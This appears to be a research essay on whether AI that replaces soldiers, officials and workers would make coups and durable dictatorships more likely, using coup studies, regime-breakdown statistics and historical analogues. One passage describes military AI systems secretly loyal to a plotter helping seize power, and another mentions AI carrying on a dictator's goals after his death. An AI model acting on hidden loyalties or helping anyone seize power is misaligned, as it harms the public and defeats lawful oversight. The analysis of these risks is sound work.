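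Sutton (2016), reviewing the book *Seizing Power*, accepts the Ghanaian evidence but is less sure about the statistics. They rely on correlations with the plotters' rank and with the outcomes of earlier coups, and high rank might matter because senior officers control more force. Albrecht and colleagues partly address this by classing plotters by their place in the political elite and not by rank alone. Gamal Abdel Nasser was only a colonel when he pushed aside General Naguib in Egypt in 1954, but he counts as an elite officer because he sat on the ruling junta. However, members of a junta presumably control more troops than other colonels do, so it remains hard to separate the effect of elite status from the effect of controlling more force.

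Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and that his data start in 1950 and so leave out the Kapp Putsch and several other important coups. Orbach has studied two of the omitted coups. In July 1944, both the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, the army's leaders seemed divided about a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered them to put it down. After that, no senior officer could support it.

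The coordination model can explain these cases if loyalty changes the payoffs. If losing is worth nothing to an officer, and he values winning against his emperor a tenth as much as winning for him, he will join the rebels only if he thinks their chance of success is above about 91%. Singh's finding may therefore hold best in countries like Ghana in the 1970s, where officers had few strong loyalties to any particular government. Even in Ghana, one of Singh's own cases is hard to fit to his finding. A 1967 coup attempt nearly succeeded because the plotters had confused the senior officers, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz thinks this shows that loyalty defeated coordination.

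The failed Turkish coup of July 2016 casts doubt on another of Singh's conclusions, that civilian protest rarely stops a coup. The rebels seized the state broadcaster and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the public by mobile phone, crowds surrounded the tanks and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach thinks plotters can no longer control what everybody else believes in a country with so many sources of news.

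### Active help and acquiescence

Separating active help from acquiescence makes these cases easier to understand. People give active help when they do something the plotters need, such as marching on the capital or keeping the ministries open. They acquiesce when they do nothing to stop the plotters. Kapp took Berlin with the active help of one brigade and the acquiescence of the army's commanders, but he could not govern once workers and officials withheld their active help.

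Plotters usually need only a few people to help them take the capital, as long as nearly everyone else with a weapon stands aside. Governing afterwards requires active help from a very large number of people. Coups that fail at the first stage usually fail because somebody fought back or the plotters lost their nerve.

AI could supply active help directly. A general who can already find one willing brigade would gain little by replacing it with machines. AI would matter much more to someone who commands no troops, or to anyone who has to run a country whose officials and workers refuse to cooperate.

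Acquiescence is harder to automate because it has to come from people and forces the plotters do not control. A very strong machine force might still obtain it indirectly, since human officers who side with the expected winner would quickly see who that was. If the other forces are also machines, they have no careers or soldiers' lives to protect, so whether they join the winner depends on their design and instructions.

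Davidson described to Filan an army in which 10% of the AI systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis. He thought the 10% would then be enough to seize power. If the 90% had instructions to defend the lawful government whatever the odds, the plotter could not bluff them and would face a force nine times as large as his own. Such systems might guard a government better than the commanders who failed Noske in 1920. But the contest would then become a battle, and Singh says coups are not battles. Sutton points out that Singh's theory depends on both sides caring most about avoiding bloodshed within the army, and that this motive disappears when the army consists of machines.

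If people know that military AI follows a rule of doing nothing in a crisis, whoever acts first can count on it not to resist, even though the rule may sound cautious.

### Refusals that nobody had to make

The evidence so far suggests that refusal defeated some seizures, but that most officers will not refuse once a coup looks likely to succeed. Judged by recorded coups alone, the dependence mechanism would be fairly weak. Those coups may understate it, however, because people who foresee refusal tend not to attempt a coup. All four failures involved a misjudgement. Kapp misjudged the workers, for instance, and Challe the conscripts.

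Dependence on soldiers, officials and workers may therefore prevent seizures of power mainly by deterring attempts, and success rates don't measure that deterrence. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu 2024, draft) treats the expected outcome as a critical influence on whether anyone attempts a coup, and estimates attempts and outcomes together in one statistical model.

In November 2020, in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin said that coup attempts involve the use or threat of force, which usually has to come from the regular military, and that the American military had internalised the norm of not interfering in politics in that way. If she is right, deterrence might help explain the absence of coups in the United States, since would-be plotters would expect the military to refuse. The norm would offer much less protection against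 a force that did not come from the regular military.

The evidence that poor odds deter plotters is mixed. Combat officers made 286 of the 477 attempts that Albrecht and colleagues recorded, although they won only 29% of them. At those odds, an officer could expect to come out ahead only if he stood to gain more than about two and a half times what he stood to lose, which seems a lot when he might lose his life. These officers either overrated their chances or acted for reasons that had little to do with the odds, such as anger or fear of arrest. Plotters like these are hard to deter, so AI that removes the need for soldiers might not lead many more of them to try.

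In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) used new data on states' security forces and sixteen case studies. She found that dividing armed power between competing forces makes coups more likely to fail, mainly because some soldiers then have a reason to resist. But this division does not reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. She told Hamilton College that such forces can cause resentment in the army.

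De Bruin's result conflicts with *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which found that coup-proofing measures deter coups. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, found that several kinds of coup-proofing also make the remaining attempts less likely to succeed. De Bruin's new data may explain part of the disagreement, but her result is a reason not to assume that measures that make coups harder also make them rarer.

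Expected refusal probably deters coups most where it is nearly certain, and only weakly where the odds of success are merely poor. In a country with frequent coups, people already attempt them with a 29% chance of success, and AI would add to attempts that are already common. In a settled democracy, AI could raise a general's chances from almost none to a level worth considering. The largest increase in attempts may therefore come in the countries with the fewest past attempts, provided that somebody there wants power.

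### Separate multipliers for attempts and successes

A forecaster can take account of this by adjusting the two parts of the coup rate separately:

new rate of successful coups = (attempt rate × attempt multiplier) × (success share × success multiplier)

Forecasters can estimate the success multiplier from case studies like the four above by judging what fraction of failed coups would have succeeded if machines had replaced the people who refused. If this fraction is f and the old success share is s, the new share for the same plotters is s + f(1 − s), so the success multiplier cannot exceed 1/s. The attempt multiplier has no practical cap, and there is hardly any data for estimating it.

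Suppose a country has one coup attempt per hundred years and 40% of attempts succeed, so its rate of successful coups is 0.4% a year. If a third of the failures came from refusals that AI would remove, the plotters who would have acted anyway would now succeed 60% of the time. Suppose AI also leads two more groups per hundred years to try, each with a 45% chance of success because they are weaker than the others.

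| | Today | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per 100 years | 1 | 3 |
| Share that succeed | 40% | 50% |
| Successful coups per 100 years | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The attempt multiplier of 3 and the success multiplier of 1.25 together raise the rate of successful coups by a factor of 3.75. The share of attempts that succeed rises by less than the original plotters' chances do, because the new plotters are less likely to succeed.

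The two multipliers can also move in opposite directions. If plotters overrate their machines, attempts might triple while the success share falls to 30%. The rate of successful coups would still rise from 0.4% to 0.9% a year. If the ruler is the one who gets reliable machines, De Bruin's results on rival forces suggest that resentful officers might try slightly more often but succeed less often. If they tried 1.2 times as often and succeeded 10% of the time, the rate of successful coups against him would fall from 0.4% to 0.12% a year.

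## How regimes that had taken power came to an end

The soldiers, officials and workers who can block a seizure of power by refusing to cooperate may also bring down a regime after it has taken power. If AI replaced them, the regime should last longer. How much longer depends on what has usually ended such regimes, because replacing these people would leave the other causes in place.

### Fallen leaders and fallen regimes

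The political scientist Milan Svolik studied dictatorships from 1946 to 2008 in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). Roughly two thirds of the dictators in his data lost power by non-constitutional means. Of those, more than two thirds fell to regime insiders, and about a fifth fell to popular uprisings or public pressure to democratise. Assassins and foreign armies removed most of the rest.

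Archigos, a second dataset of political leaders, shows a similar pattern. The working paper *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* attributes 246 of the dataset's 374 irregular exits from office (65.8%) to coups. It also cites a finding by Frantz and Stein that coups make up only about a third of all exits in autocracies. The two figures are compatible because the second includes leaders who died in office or left under the normal rules. Of all Svolik's dictators, including those who left in these ways, insiders removed about 45% and the public about 13%.

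These figures are for leaders, and a regime can outlive its leader, as Argentina's military regime did. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) covers regimes, defined by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. By this definition, the Shah's regime in Iran ended in 1979 because clerics replaced his inner circle, although the country remained a dictatorship. Between 1946 and 2010, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy.

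Geddes and colleagues' data cover 280 autocratic regimes and 4,587 country-years. In 2010, 54 of the regimes were still in power, so 226 had ended, which gives a breakdown hazard of about 4.9% a year. If that hazard were constant, half of all regimes would end within about 14 years, which matches the median that Geddes and colleagues report. Leaders last about seven years on average, so a forecaster who used leaders' tenure to predict how long regimes last would underestimate it by about half.

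Breakdown rates differ widely between kinds of dictatorship. About 2% of monarchies break down each year, compared with about 13% of military regimes, in which other officers can restrain the leader. In a *personalist* regime, one man controls policy and appointments, with no strong party or united army to restrain him. The median personalist or military regime lasts only eight years.

A ruler who replaced his followers with machines would look like an extreme personalist, since nobody could restrain him. This might not shorten his regime's life, though, because past personalist rulers weakened their parties and armies while still needing the people in them, and he would not need those people. The effect of personal rule also varies by regime type. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) find in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that it makes military-led regimes more durable and party-based ones less so.

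### Competing risks

In statistics, *competing risks* are causes that could each end something, and only the first to occur counts. If a patient has both cancer and heart disease, completely curing the cancer leaves his heart disease untreated, and he lives longer with the risk of a heart attack.

For a regime, let h₁ be the yearly hazard of removal by the public, h₂ the hazard of removal by insiders and h₃ the hazard from everything else. Over a very short interval, the chance of two endings at once is negligible, so the hazards add up:

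h = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

If h stays constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), and the average survival time is 1/h years. (Compounding the hazard once a year, as in the earlier examples, gives almost the same answers.)

An illustrative total hazard of 5%, close to the figure from Geddes and colleagues, can be split using Svolik's shares of two thirds for insiders and a fifth for the public. If the hazards keep the same proportions over time, each cause's share of the endings equals its share of the total hazard.

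| | Public | Insiders | Other | Total hazard per year | Average survival | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 1.0% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 20 years | 0.7% |
| No removals by the public | 0 | 3.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 25 years | 1.8% |
| Insider removals halved as well | 0 | 1.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 43 years | 10% |
| No insider removals either | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 150 years | 51% |

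In this example, eliminating the risk of removal by the public would extend a regime's life by five years on average, but the regime would still have less than a one-in-fifty chance of lasting a century. For an even chance, the total risk of the regime ending would have to fall by about 86%, to about 0.69% a year. That would require preventing practically every removal by the public and by insiders.

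Later cuts in risk lengthen a regime's expected life more than earlier ones. Removing the first percentage point adds five years to the average, while removing the last 1.7 points of insider risk adds more than a hundred. A forecaster who is unsure how much AI will help a ruler should therefore average the survival chances rather than the hazards. If the forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to change nothing or to remove both the public and the insider risk, the regime's chance of lasting a century is about 26%, halfway between 0.7% (no change) and 51% (both risks removed). Averaging the two hazards first would give 2.8% a year and a chance of only 6%.

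The starting hazard matters as much as the cuts. The cuts in the third row reduce the total hazard by 53%. For a monarchy with a 2% annual hazard, this would raise the chance of lasting a century from 14% to 39%. For a military regime with a 13% annual hazard, it would extend the average life from about 8 years to 16, but the chance of lasting a century would still be about 0.2%.

A single average hazard also understates how many regimes last a very long time. If half of a group of new regimes had an annual hazard of 13% and the other half 2%, almost none of the first half would be left after a century, but 14% of the second half would be, so about 7% of the whole group would survive. Applying the group's initial average hazard of 7.5% to every regime would give a survival rate of about 0.06%. If AI moved even a small fraction of regimes into a very durable class, the average would change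 little, but most regimes still standing a century later would come from that fraction.

### How reliable the shares are

The table applies shares from Svolik's count of leaders to a hazard rate for regimes, which probably exaggerates the part played by insiders. The count includes leaders removed by insiders even when the same group stayed in charge and the regime survived. It also leaves out constitutional exits, some of which end regimes, as when Mexico's ruling party lost power in the 2000 election.

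Suppose, using invented figures, that the true shares for regimes are 40% for insiders, 35% for the public and 25% for everything else. Ending removals by the public would then cut the annual hazard from 5% to 3.25% and raise the chance of lasting a century to about 4%, twice the figure in the table. Halving removals by insiders as well would cut the hazard to 2.25% and raise the chance to about 10%, nearly the same as before. The shares therefore have a large effect on the chance of lasting a century if AI protects a ruler only from the public, and a much smaller effect if it also protects him from insiders.

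The mix of causes has also changed. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that since the end of the Cold War, coups have caused a smaller share of exits and popular protest a larger one. Military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% when they wrote. For a forecast about the 2030s, a tally that starts in 1946 therefore gives too much weight to coups and too little to protest.

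Over a longer period, regimes have broken down in waves. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, recorded more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016, including democracies and colonies. About a fifth of existing regimes broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% broke down each year. Uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s and rose again in the last decade of the data. If regimes fall in waves, a ruler's risk depends heavily on events in other countries, and a constant hazard is only a rough average over calm and turbulent periods.

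Djuve and colleagues also require less change before they say that a regime has ended. They count 925 regimes in the countries and years for which Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, but Djuve and colleagues end one regime with the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and another with the coup of 1953, which removed an elected prime minister and left the Shah ruling in person. Some of the endings they count are changes that rulers made themselves. By their rules, a junta that turns itself into a one-party state has ended its regime, but the same people may still be in charge. Such endings should not count as evidence against entrenchment.

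A looser definition of survival gives higher survival rates. Geddes and colleagues compare regimes with *spells*, unbroken periods in which a country is undemocratic, whoever rules it. On one common measure, the median spell lasts 28 years, twice as long as the median regime. If the risk of ending is constant, a spell has about a 2.5% chance of ending each year and an 8% chance of lasting a century. Counting whether a country stays undemocratic, rather than whether the same group still rules, therefore raises the chance of survival about as much as the cuts in the table's third row.

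### Causes that affect each other

Adding up hazards is always valid, but subtracting one assumes that the others stay the same, and often they would not. Tunisia's president, Zine Ben Ali, fled in January 2011 after weeks of protests. Soldiers and civilians who had previously supported his rule then worked with others to move the country towards democracy, so protesters and insiders both had a part in ending the regime. Djuve and colleagues allow for such cases, including popular revolts that lead to military coups, by recording every relevant cause as well as a main one.

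If protest often gives insiders their opportunity, a ruler with nothing to fear from crowds would also face fewer removals by insiders. Suppose a quarter of the insider removals in the table needed a crowd in the streets first. His total hazard would then fall to about 3.2% rather than 4%, and his regime's chance of lasting a century would be about 4%.

Rulers also trade the risk of revolution against the risk of a coup. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimate the two risks separately and test whether leaders change their institutions in response. They theorise that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and become more autocratic when the elite is. A ruler with no need to placate the public could become more autocratic whenever he liked, which should lower the risk from insiders too.

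AI might instead make removal by insiders more likely. Members of a ruling group often tolerate a bad leader because a quarrel among them might let the public overthrow the regime, and they could all then lose their property or their lives. If machines made revolution impossible, that reason for staying together would be gone. A 30% rise in the insider hazard, from 3.3% to 4.3%, would cancel out the gain in regime survival from ending removals by the public. Both effects are plausible, but neither is measured well enough to justify a correction in one direction, so it makes sense to keep the simple subtraction as the central case and widen the range around it.

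### Which endings depend on mass cooperation

Defection by soldiers and police matters most clearly in popular uprisings. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan argue in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) that non-violent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, partly because a large peaceful movement makes soldiers and police more likely to change sides. A ruler whose machines did the policing would not have this weakness. But defection and victory can go together without one causing the other. If soldiers, like the Ghanaian officers whom Singh interviewed, prefer to be on the winning side, many will desert a ruler only when he already seems finished. Some uprisings would have succeeded without these defections because the ruler's allies had abandoned him or his money had run out. Replacing the police would therefore stop fewer uprisings from succeeding than the number in which the police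 defected, although better surveillance might prevent others from starting.

Removal by insiders needs far fewer people. Obedient machines could stop officers from storming the palace, but ministers or relatives may need only the ruler's guards to have him arrested at a meeting. If machines replaced the guards too, he would depend on whoever instructed the machines. AI would also leave in place most quarrels among insiders over money, policy and succession. The table's halving of the insider hazard is therefore a guess about how many plots need many followers. The historical tallies can't confirm it because they don't record how many people each plot required.

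Some regimes end because their rulers agree to leave, as Ghana's military government did. Military rulers who face an economic crisis or active popular opposition have often negotiated a return to the barracks, and Geddes and colleagues find that military regimes end without coercion more often than with it. This probably explains much of their high hazard of ending. AI could make such agreements less necessary. It could also leave the ruler with no army to go back to, which would make his prospects after leaving office much worse. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) concludes that the way leaders lose office strongly affects what happens to them afterwards. In the data used by Geddes and colleagues, 69% of fallen personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes, in which a ruling party controls policy and appointments. Coercion ended more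 than 80% of personalist regimes.

A ruler's death is the rarest direct cause of regime breakdown in the records of Djuve and colleagues, and families or parties have often managed the handover. But his death is a greater threat to a regime built around one man than to one run by a party. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists succession, external competition and internal resistance as the three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes. It suggests that a dictator could instruct an AI system to go on pursuing his goals after he died. Such a system would replace the heir as well as the followers, and it would have to be much more reliable than one that only policed a city.

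Of the ways regimes end, defeat by a foreign power depends least on the cooperation of the regime's own people. 80,000 Hours points out that foreign armies brought down Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. Willing soldiers help a regime defend itself, and a state that fights with machines would not have to worry about conscripts surrendering, but its enemies may have machines too.

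Data that start in 1946 make the danger of foreign overthrow look small. Geddes and colleagues note only three regimes that ended through foreign occupation with no domestic opposition fighting alongside the invaders: the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. Djuve and colleagues find that interstate wars and foreign interventions have each ended more regimes than uprisings have since 1789, with peaks around the Napoleonic wars and the end of the Second World War. The comparison is loose, because their list includes colonies and democracies, but it suggests that the 0.7% for other causes in the table reflects an unusually peaceful period.

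If several states were racing to build the strongest AI, foreign defeat could become more likely for most of them. If foreign defeat accounts for 0.3 percentage points of the 0.7% and became five times as likely, the regime in the third row of the table, with no removals by the public and half as many by insiders, would have a total annual hazard of about 3.5%. Its chance of lasting a century would fall from 10% to 3%. The added risk of foreign defeat would outweigh the benefit of facing no removal by the public.

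80,000 Hours argues that a state with a large enough lead in AI could dominate the others, by conquest or by threat, and then watch its former rivals for any sign of new strength. That state's hazard of foreign defeat would fall close to zero. For the regime in the last row of the table, this would raise the chance of lasting a century from 51% to about 69%, but at most one regime in the world could have this advantage.

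## Historical rulers who needed fewer people

No ruler has yet replaced his followers with machines, but some have come to need fewer people for other reasons. Oil income lets a government fund itself without taxing workers, and soldiers bought or hired abroad let a ruler fight without arming his own subjects. Governments that raised mass armies, by contrast, came to need millions of ordinary men. How long these rulers and regimes lasted is the closest we have to a measurement of the hazard multiplier.

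### Oil money and dictators

An oil industry needs few workers, and a government can hire many of them from abroad. Dictatorships with a lot of oil tend to last longer than others, but oil may not be the reason. The Al Khalifa family had already ruled Bahrain for about 150 years when drillers struck oil there in 1932.

Brausmann and Grieg (2023), in *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators*, avoided this problem by using the timing of giant oil discoveries (at least 500 million barrels), which is partly luck because a dictator can order a search but can't choose the year it succeeds. The data cover 527 autocratic leaders in 121 countries since 1875, 79 of whom had at least one giant discovery while in office. A giant discovery lowered a leader's hazard of removal by a domestic coup, assassination or revolution by 30% to 50% (a multiplier of 0.5 to 0.7). A leader who would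 otherwise have fallen five years after the discovery lasted about eleven and a half.

Two checks make it more likely that the oil itself caused the change. When Brausmann and Grieg moved each discovery five years back in time, the effect vanished, so leaders were not already becoming safer before oil was found. Heavier drilling did not protect leaders, and if anything it was associated with a higher hazard of losing power.

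These figures are for leaders, and regimes may gain less. The illustrative regime has a 5% annual hazard, 4.3 points of which come from insiders and the public. If regimes gained as much as leaders, its hazard would fall to between 2.9% and 3.7%, and its chance of lasting a century would rise from 0.7% to between 2% and 6%.

Rulers were safer mainly because opponents waited longer before attempting a coup, and less because a smaller share of attempts succeeded. This fits the earlier suggestion that a ruler's strength works mainly by deterring coup attempts.

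Oil could have made rulers less secure, because it also gives their opponents more reason to seize power. In Brausmann and Grieg's model, the ruler spends money on his defence while his opponents buy weapons and choose when to strike. A small discovery can shorten his time in office, but a large one lengthens it. The ruler also gets money before his opponents do. Production usually starts six to eight years after a discovery, but foreign lenders will lend to a sitting government immediately and rarely to rebels.

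AI would also make control of the state more valuable, since whoever seized it could run the state with few helpers. But a ruler would not necessarily get the best systems before his rivals did. If he got them late, this added value might prompt more attempts to seize power than his defences deterred.

### Oil money and regimes

*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013) has the best estimates for whole regimes, covering 114 countries between 1947 and 2007. In an average year, a dictatorship had a 2.4% chance of falling to a rival autocratic group and a 2.2% chance of giving way to democracy. The paper separates each country's average oil income from the rises and falls around that average. The rises and falls are more informative because they let us compare a country with itself, so its geography or religion can't explain the result.

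A rise of one standard deviation in a country's oil income, a typical swing that here means roughly a tripling per head, cut the odds of losing power to a rival autocratic group by about 27%. Odds and hazards are almost the same for events this rare, so the hazard multiplier is about 0.73. The standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.0, so the effect could be large or close to zero. Oil did not appear to reduce the chance of democratisation, for which the best estimate is a multiplier of 1.13, with an interval from about 0.8 to 1.6.

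For all breakdowns together, the multiplier is about 0.83, although this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from 1. It would lower the annual hazard from 4.6% to 3.8% and raise the average regime's life from 22 years to 26. If the pattern held for a thirtyfold rise in oil income, which is a long way to extrapolate, the hazard of losing power to rivals would fall by about 60%. The total hazard would fall by only about a third, because the risk of democratisation would not change.

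This result is awkward for the argument about AI, because the oil income protected the ruler from other would-be autocrats, whereas one would expect a ruler who no longer needs taxpayers to be safer from the public. Wright and colleagues found that dictatorships with rising oil income spend more on their armies, which may deter coups. Oil money thus removed the ruler's need for taxpayers and helped him buy the army's loyalty.

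Resource wealth may also protect new regimes the most. Brausmann and Grieg found that a resource discovery extended a leader's rule more if it came early in their tenure. In Wright and colleagues' data, the protection seems concentrated in a regime's first ten years, though that pattern could be chance. If it is real, a new dictator would gain more from AI than an established one.

### The dispute about oil and democracy

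Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had mistaken lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. They used data going back to 1800, compared each country with itself over time, and found no evidence that oil blocks democracy.

Wright and colleagues agree that changes in a country's oil income don't affect its chances of democratising, but they object to two features of this kind of analysis. Haber and Menaldo's main model of transitions leaves out every country that never moved between dictatorship and democracy, which cuts the sample from 165 countries to 80 and drops many of the states with the most oil. Measures of how democratic a country is can also miss the replacement of one dictatorship by another. Wright and colleagues found that a widely used index of instability from the Polity project, which scores countries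 from autocratic to democratic, did not change around the coups that brought Muammar Qaddafi to power in Libya in 1969 and Idi Amin in Uganda in 1971. The index missed 57 regime collapses of this kind.

Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, also re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data. According to *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020), their work supports the view that oil has stabilised dictatorships mainly since the late 1970s. Before governments nationalised their oil industries, foreign companies took most of the revenue, so even rulers of oil-rich countries still needed their taxpayers. Wright and colleagues tested for a change after 1979 and found that oil then protected dictators somewhat more against rivals, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

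Haber and Menaldo's doubts hold up fairly well on the narrow question of democratisation. The oil data give a forecaster no grounds for multiplying the risk of popular removal by 0.1 when a ruler no longer needs workers.

Oil did not entirely end rulers' dependence on workers, either. Few Iranians worked in the oil industry, but their strikes in late 1978 cut off most of the Shah's exports, and his regime fell within months. *Curving the Resource Curse* reports a growing consensus that oil-rich autocrats often face violent challenges even though they seem to suppress other kinds of pressure easily.

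### Slave soldiers

From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers built armies of *mamluks*, slaves imported from non-Muslim lands and trained as soldiers. A mamluk had no local land or relatives, so in theory he owed everything to his master. Rulers with these armies no longer needed local notables to raise troops, whereas kings in Western Europe relied on lords who supplied knights in return for land and privileges.

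Christian kings came to reign longer than Muslim sultans, even though the kings depended more on their notables for troops. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, found that rulers in the two regions stayed in power for similar periods in the eighth century, and that kings then reigned increasingly longer than sultans. They argue that feudal lords could bargain with a king and limit what he did, and that these limits made his rule more stable. Notables whose troops the sultan did not need had little to bargain with.

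This finding is hard to convert into a multiplier. The two regions also differed in their rules of succession, and a sultan's many sons could all have a claim to the throne. The gap could also have opened because kings became safer, in which case the mamluks kept sultans from becoming safer too but did not make them fall more often than before. To use invented numbers, if kings reigned for 15 years on average and sultans for 10, the sultans' hazard would be 1.5 times as high, and the armies would account for only part of the difference.

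The danger from the soldiers themselves is easier to establish. In 861, Turkish guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in Samarra, and over the next nine years their officers installed four more caliphs and removed at least three of them. In Egypt in 1250, mamluks killed the new sultan, Turanshah, who had been favouring his own men over his father's. Their regime ruled Egypt and Syria until the Ottoman conquest of 1517 (Petry, *The Mamluk Sultanate*).

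That regime lasted 267 years under about fifty sultans, who held power for a little over five years each on average. Their hazard of losing the throne, by death or otherwise, was nearly 20% a year, yet the regime outlived almost every modern dictatorship. So replacing local soldiers was bad for the individual ruler but, in this case, apparently very good for the group around him. A single long-lived regime is weak evidence, since people remember Cairo because it lasted. But a forecaster should decide whether a multiplier applies to a ruler or to his regime, because the same change can push the two hazards in opposite directions.

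### Foreign recruits

In the twentieth century, some rulers hired foreigners for the same reason that sultans had bought them. Bahrain has a Sunni royal family and a mostly Shia population, and it recruits many of its police and soldiers from Sunni communities in countries such as Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. When mass protests began there in February 2011, Tunisia's army had just declined to save President Ben Ali, and Egypt's generals had pushed out President Mubarak. Bahrain's security forces did not change sides. They cleared the protesters' main camp in March, and the monarchy survived.

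Foreign recruits are only one possible reason Bahrain's ruler survived the uprising. Many of the Bahrainis in the security forces were also Sunni and had their own reasons to fear a revolution, and Saudi Arabia sent troops two days before the police cleared the camp. A single case cannot separate these explanations, so Bahrain shows only that a ruler can survive a very large uprising when his forces have few ties to the crowd.

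Loyal foreign soldiers have also failed to save a ruler. When a crowd attacked the Tuileries palace in Paris in August 1792, much of the French National Guard joined the attackers, while the king's Swiss Guards fought and several hundred of them died. Louis XVI lost his powers the same day. The Swiss Guards had stayed loyal, but there were fewer than a thousand of them. An army that could build machines by the hundred thousand would not have this limit.

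Bahrain's recruits have not tried to take power. They are individuals with salaries and residence permits, and their senior commanders are Bahrainis, many of them from the royal family. Mamluk officers, by contrast, came from the mamluks' own ranks and could act together. The danger a substitute poses to the ruler may therefore depend more on who commands it than on where it comes from.

### Mass armies and the vote

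If rulers treat people better when they need them as soldiers, political rights should grow and shrink with the size of armies. There are some famous examples of rights expanding as armies grew. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners for the vote adopted the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle", and parliament extended the vote to most men in 1909. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions, and let men who had served in the war vote from the age of 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam draft.

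Conscription was neither necessary nor sufficient for people to gain political rights. Prussia had general conscription from 1814 but kept a voting system that favoured the rich until 1918. Russia adopted conscription in 1874 and had no national parliament until 1906. Stalin commanded one of the largest armies in history and did not have to give his soldiers any political rights. New Zealand gave all adult men the vote in 1879 without a mass army. Conscription may still have helped campaigners where they could already organise and parties already competed.

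Mass armies could still make a regime easier to overthrow, whether or not they led to wider voting rights. In early 1917, soldiers of the Petrograd garrison, many of them recent recruits, refused to keep shooting at crowds and joined the revolution. The Tsar abdicated within days. But an army raised under the same conscription law had suppressed the revolution of 1905, so the army's size alone did not determine whether the regime survived. These two cases provide no basis for a numerical multiplier.

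The end of conscription is a better test for AI, because it reduced an existing dependence. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither government took the vote away from young men afterwards. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people can keep rights for decades after one reason for granting them has gone. It is a weak test, though, since both governments still needed the same people as workers, taxpayers and voters.

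### The range that these cases allow

| Case | Whose cooperation mattered less | Multiplier on the ruler's or regime's hazard | Threat from the substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant oil discovery (Brausmann and Grieg) | Taxpayers | 0.5 to 0.7, for violent removal of leaders | Small groups of oil workers could strike |
| Tripled oil income (Wright and colleagues) | Taxpayers | About 0.83, for all regime breakdowns | As above |
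| Slave armies (Blaydes and Chaney) | Local notables | Probably above 1 for rulers, size unknown | Soldiers killed rulers and took the throne |
| Foreign recruits in Bahrain | Soldiers from the majority population | Probably below 1, not measured | None so far |
| End of conscription in Britain and the United States | Young men | No visible effect | None |

A multiplier of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 on a regime's breakdown hazard covers these cases, with 0.8 as a reasonable middle value. The low end comes from the largest estimate for leaders, and the high end is a guess, since nobody has a clean figure for slave armies. If the annual hazard is 5%, a regime's chance of lasting a century is 8% with a multiplier of 0.5, about 2% with 0.8, and less than 0.1% with 1.5. An even chance would require cutting the hazard by 86%, far more than in any of these cases.

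The cases are less useful for seizures of power. The mamluks greatly helped one kind of plotter, the commander of the ruler's own troops. The evidence on self-coups is only indirect. Brausmann and Grieg cite a model by Caselli and Tesei in which higher prices for a country's main export make weak autocracies more autocratic but hardly affect democracies or strong autocracies. Norway, which struck oil in 1969 as an established democracy, has remained one. A windfall seems to help a leader dismantle checks that are already weak, so a single self-coup multiplier for all countries would probably be wrong.

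AI could fall outside the historical range because these rulers all still depended on people. A sultan who no longer needed notables needed mamluks instead, and an oil-rich dictator needed a well-paid army and people to run the wells. No ruler in these data had machines that did the work of soldiers, officials and workers together, so these cases show the effect of removing only part of the hazard of regime breakdown.

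The human substitutes also had their own interests, which grew over time. The Ottoman sultans' Janissaries began as slave soldiers whom the state took as boys from Christian families. They later won the right to marry, went into trade and enrolled their sons. In 1622, they deposed and killed Sultan Osman II, who they believed was planning to replace them. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826, but only after building a new force to use against it. Machines would have no families or pensions to protect. If they also had no aims of their own and only the ruler could command them, the danger that cancelled out the sultans' gains would disappear, and the multiplier could fall well below 0.5.

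The oil studies also measure an advantage over rulers who found no oil. A dictator who found a giant field became richer, while his opponents mostly did not. If opposition groups and neighbouring states get AI at about the same time as the ruler, he may gain less than an oil-rich dictator did, even though AI could replace many more people.

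## Partial automation and the people a ruler would still need

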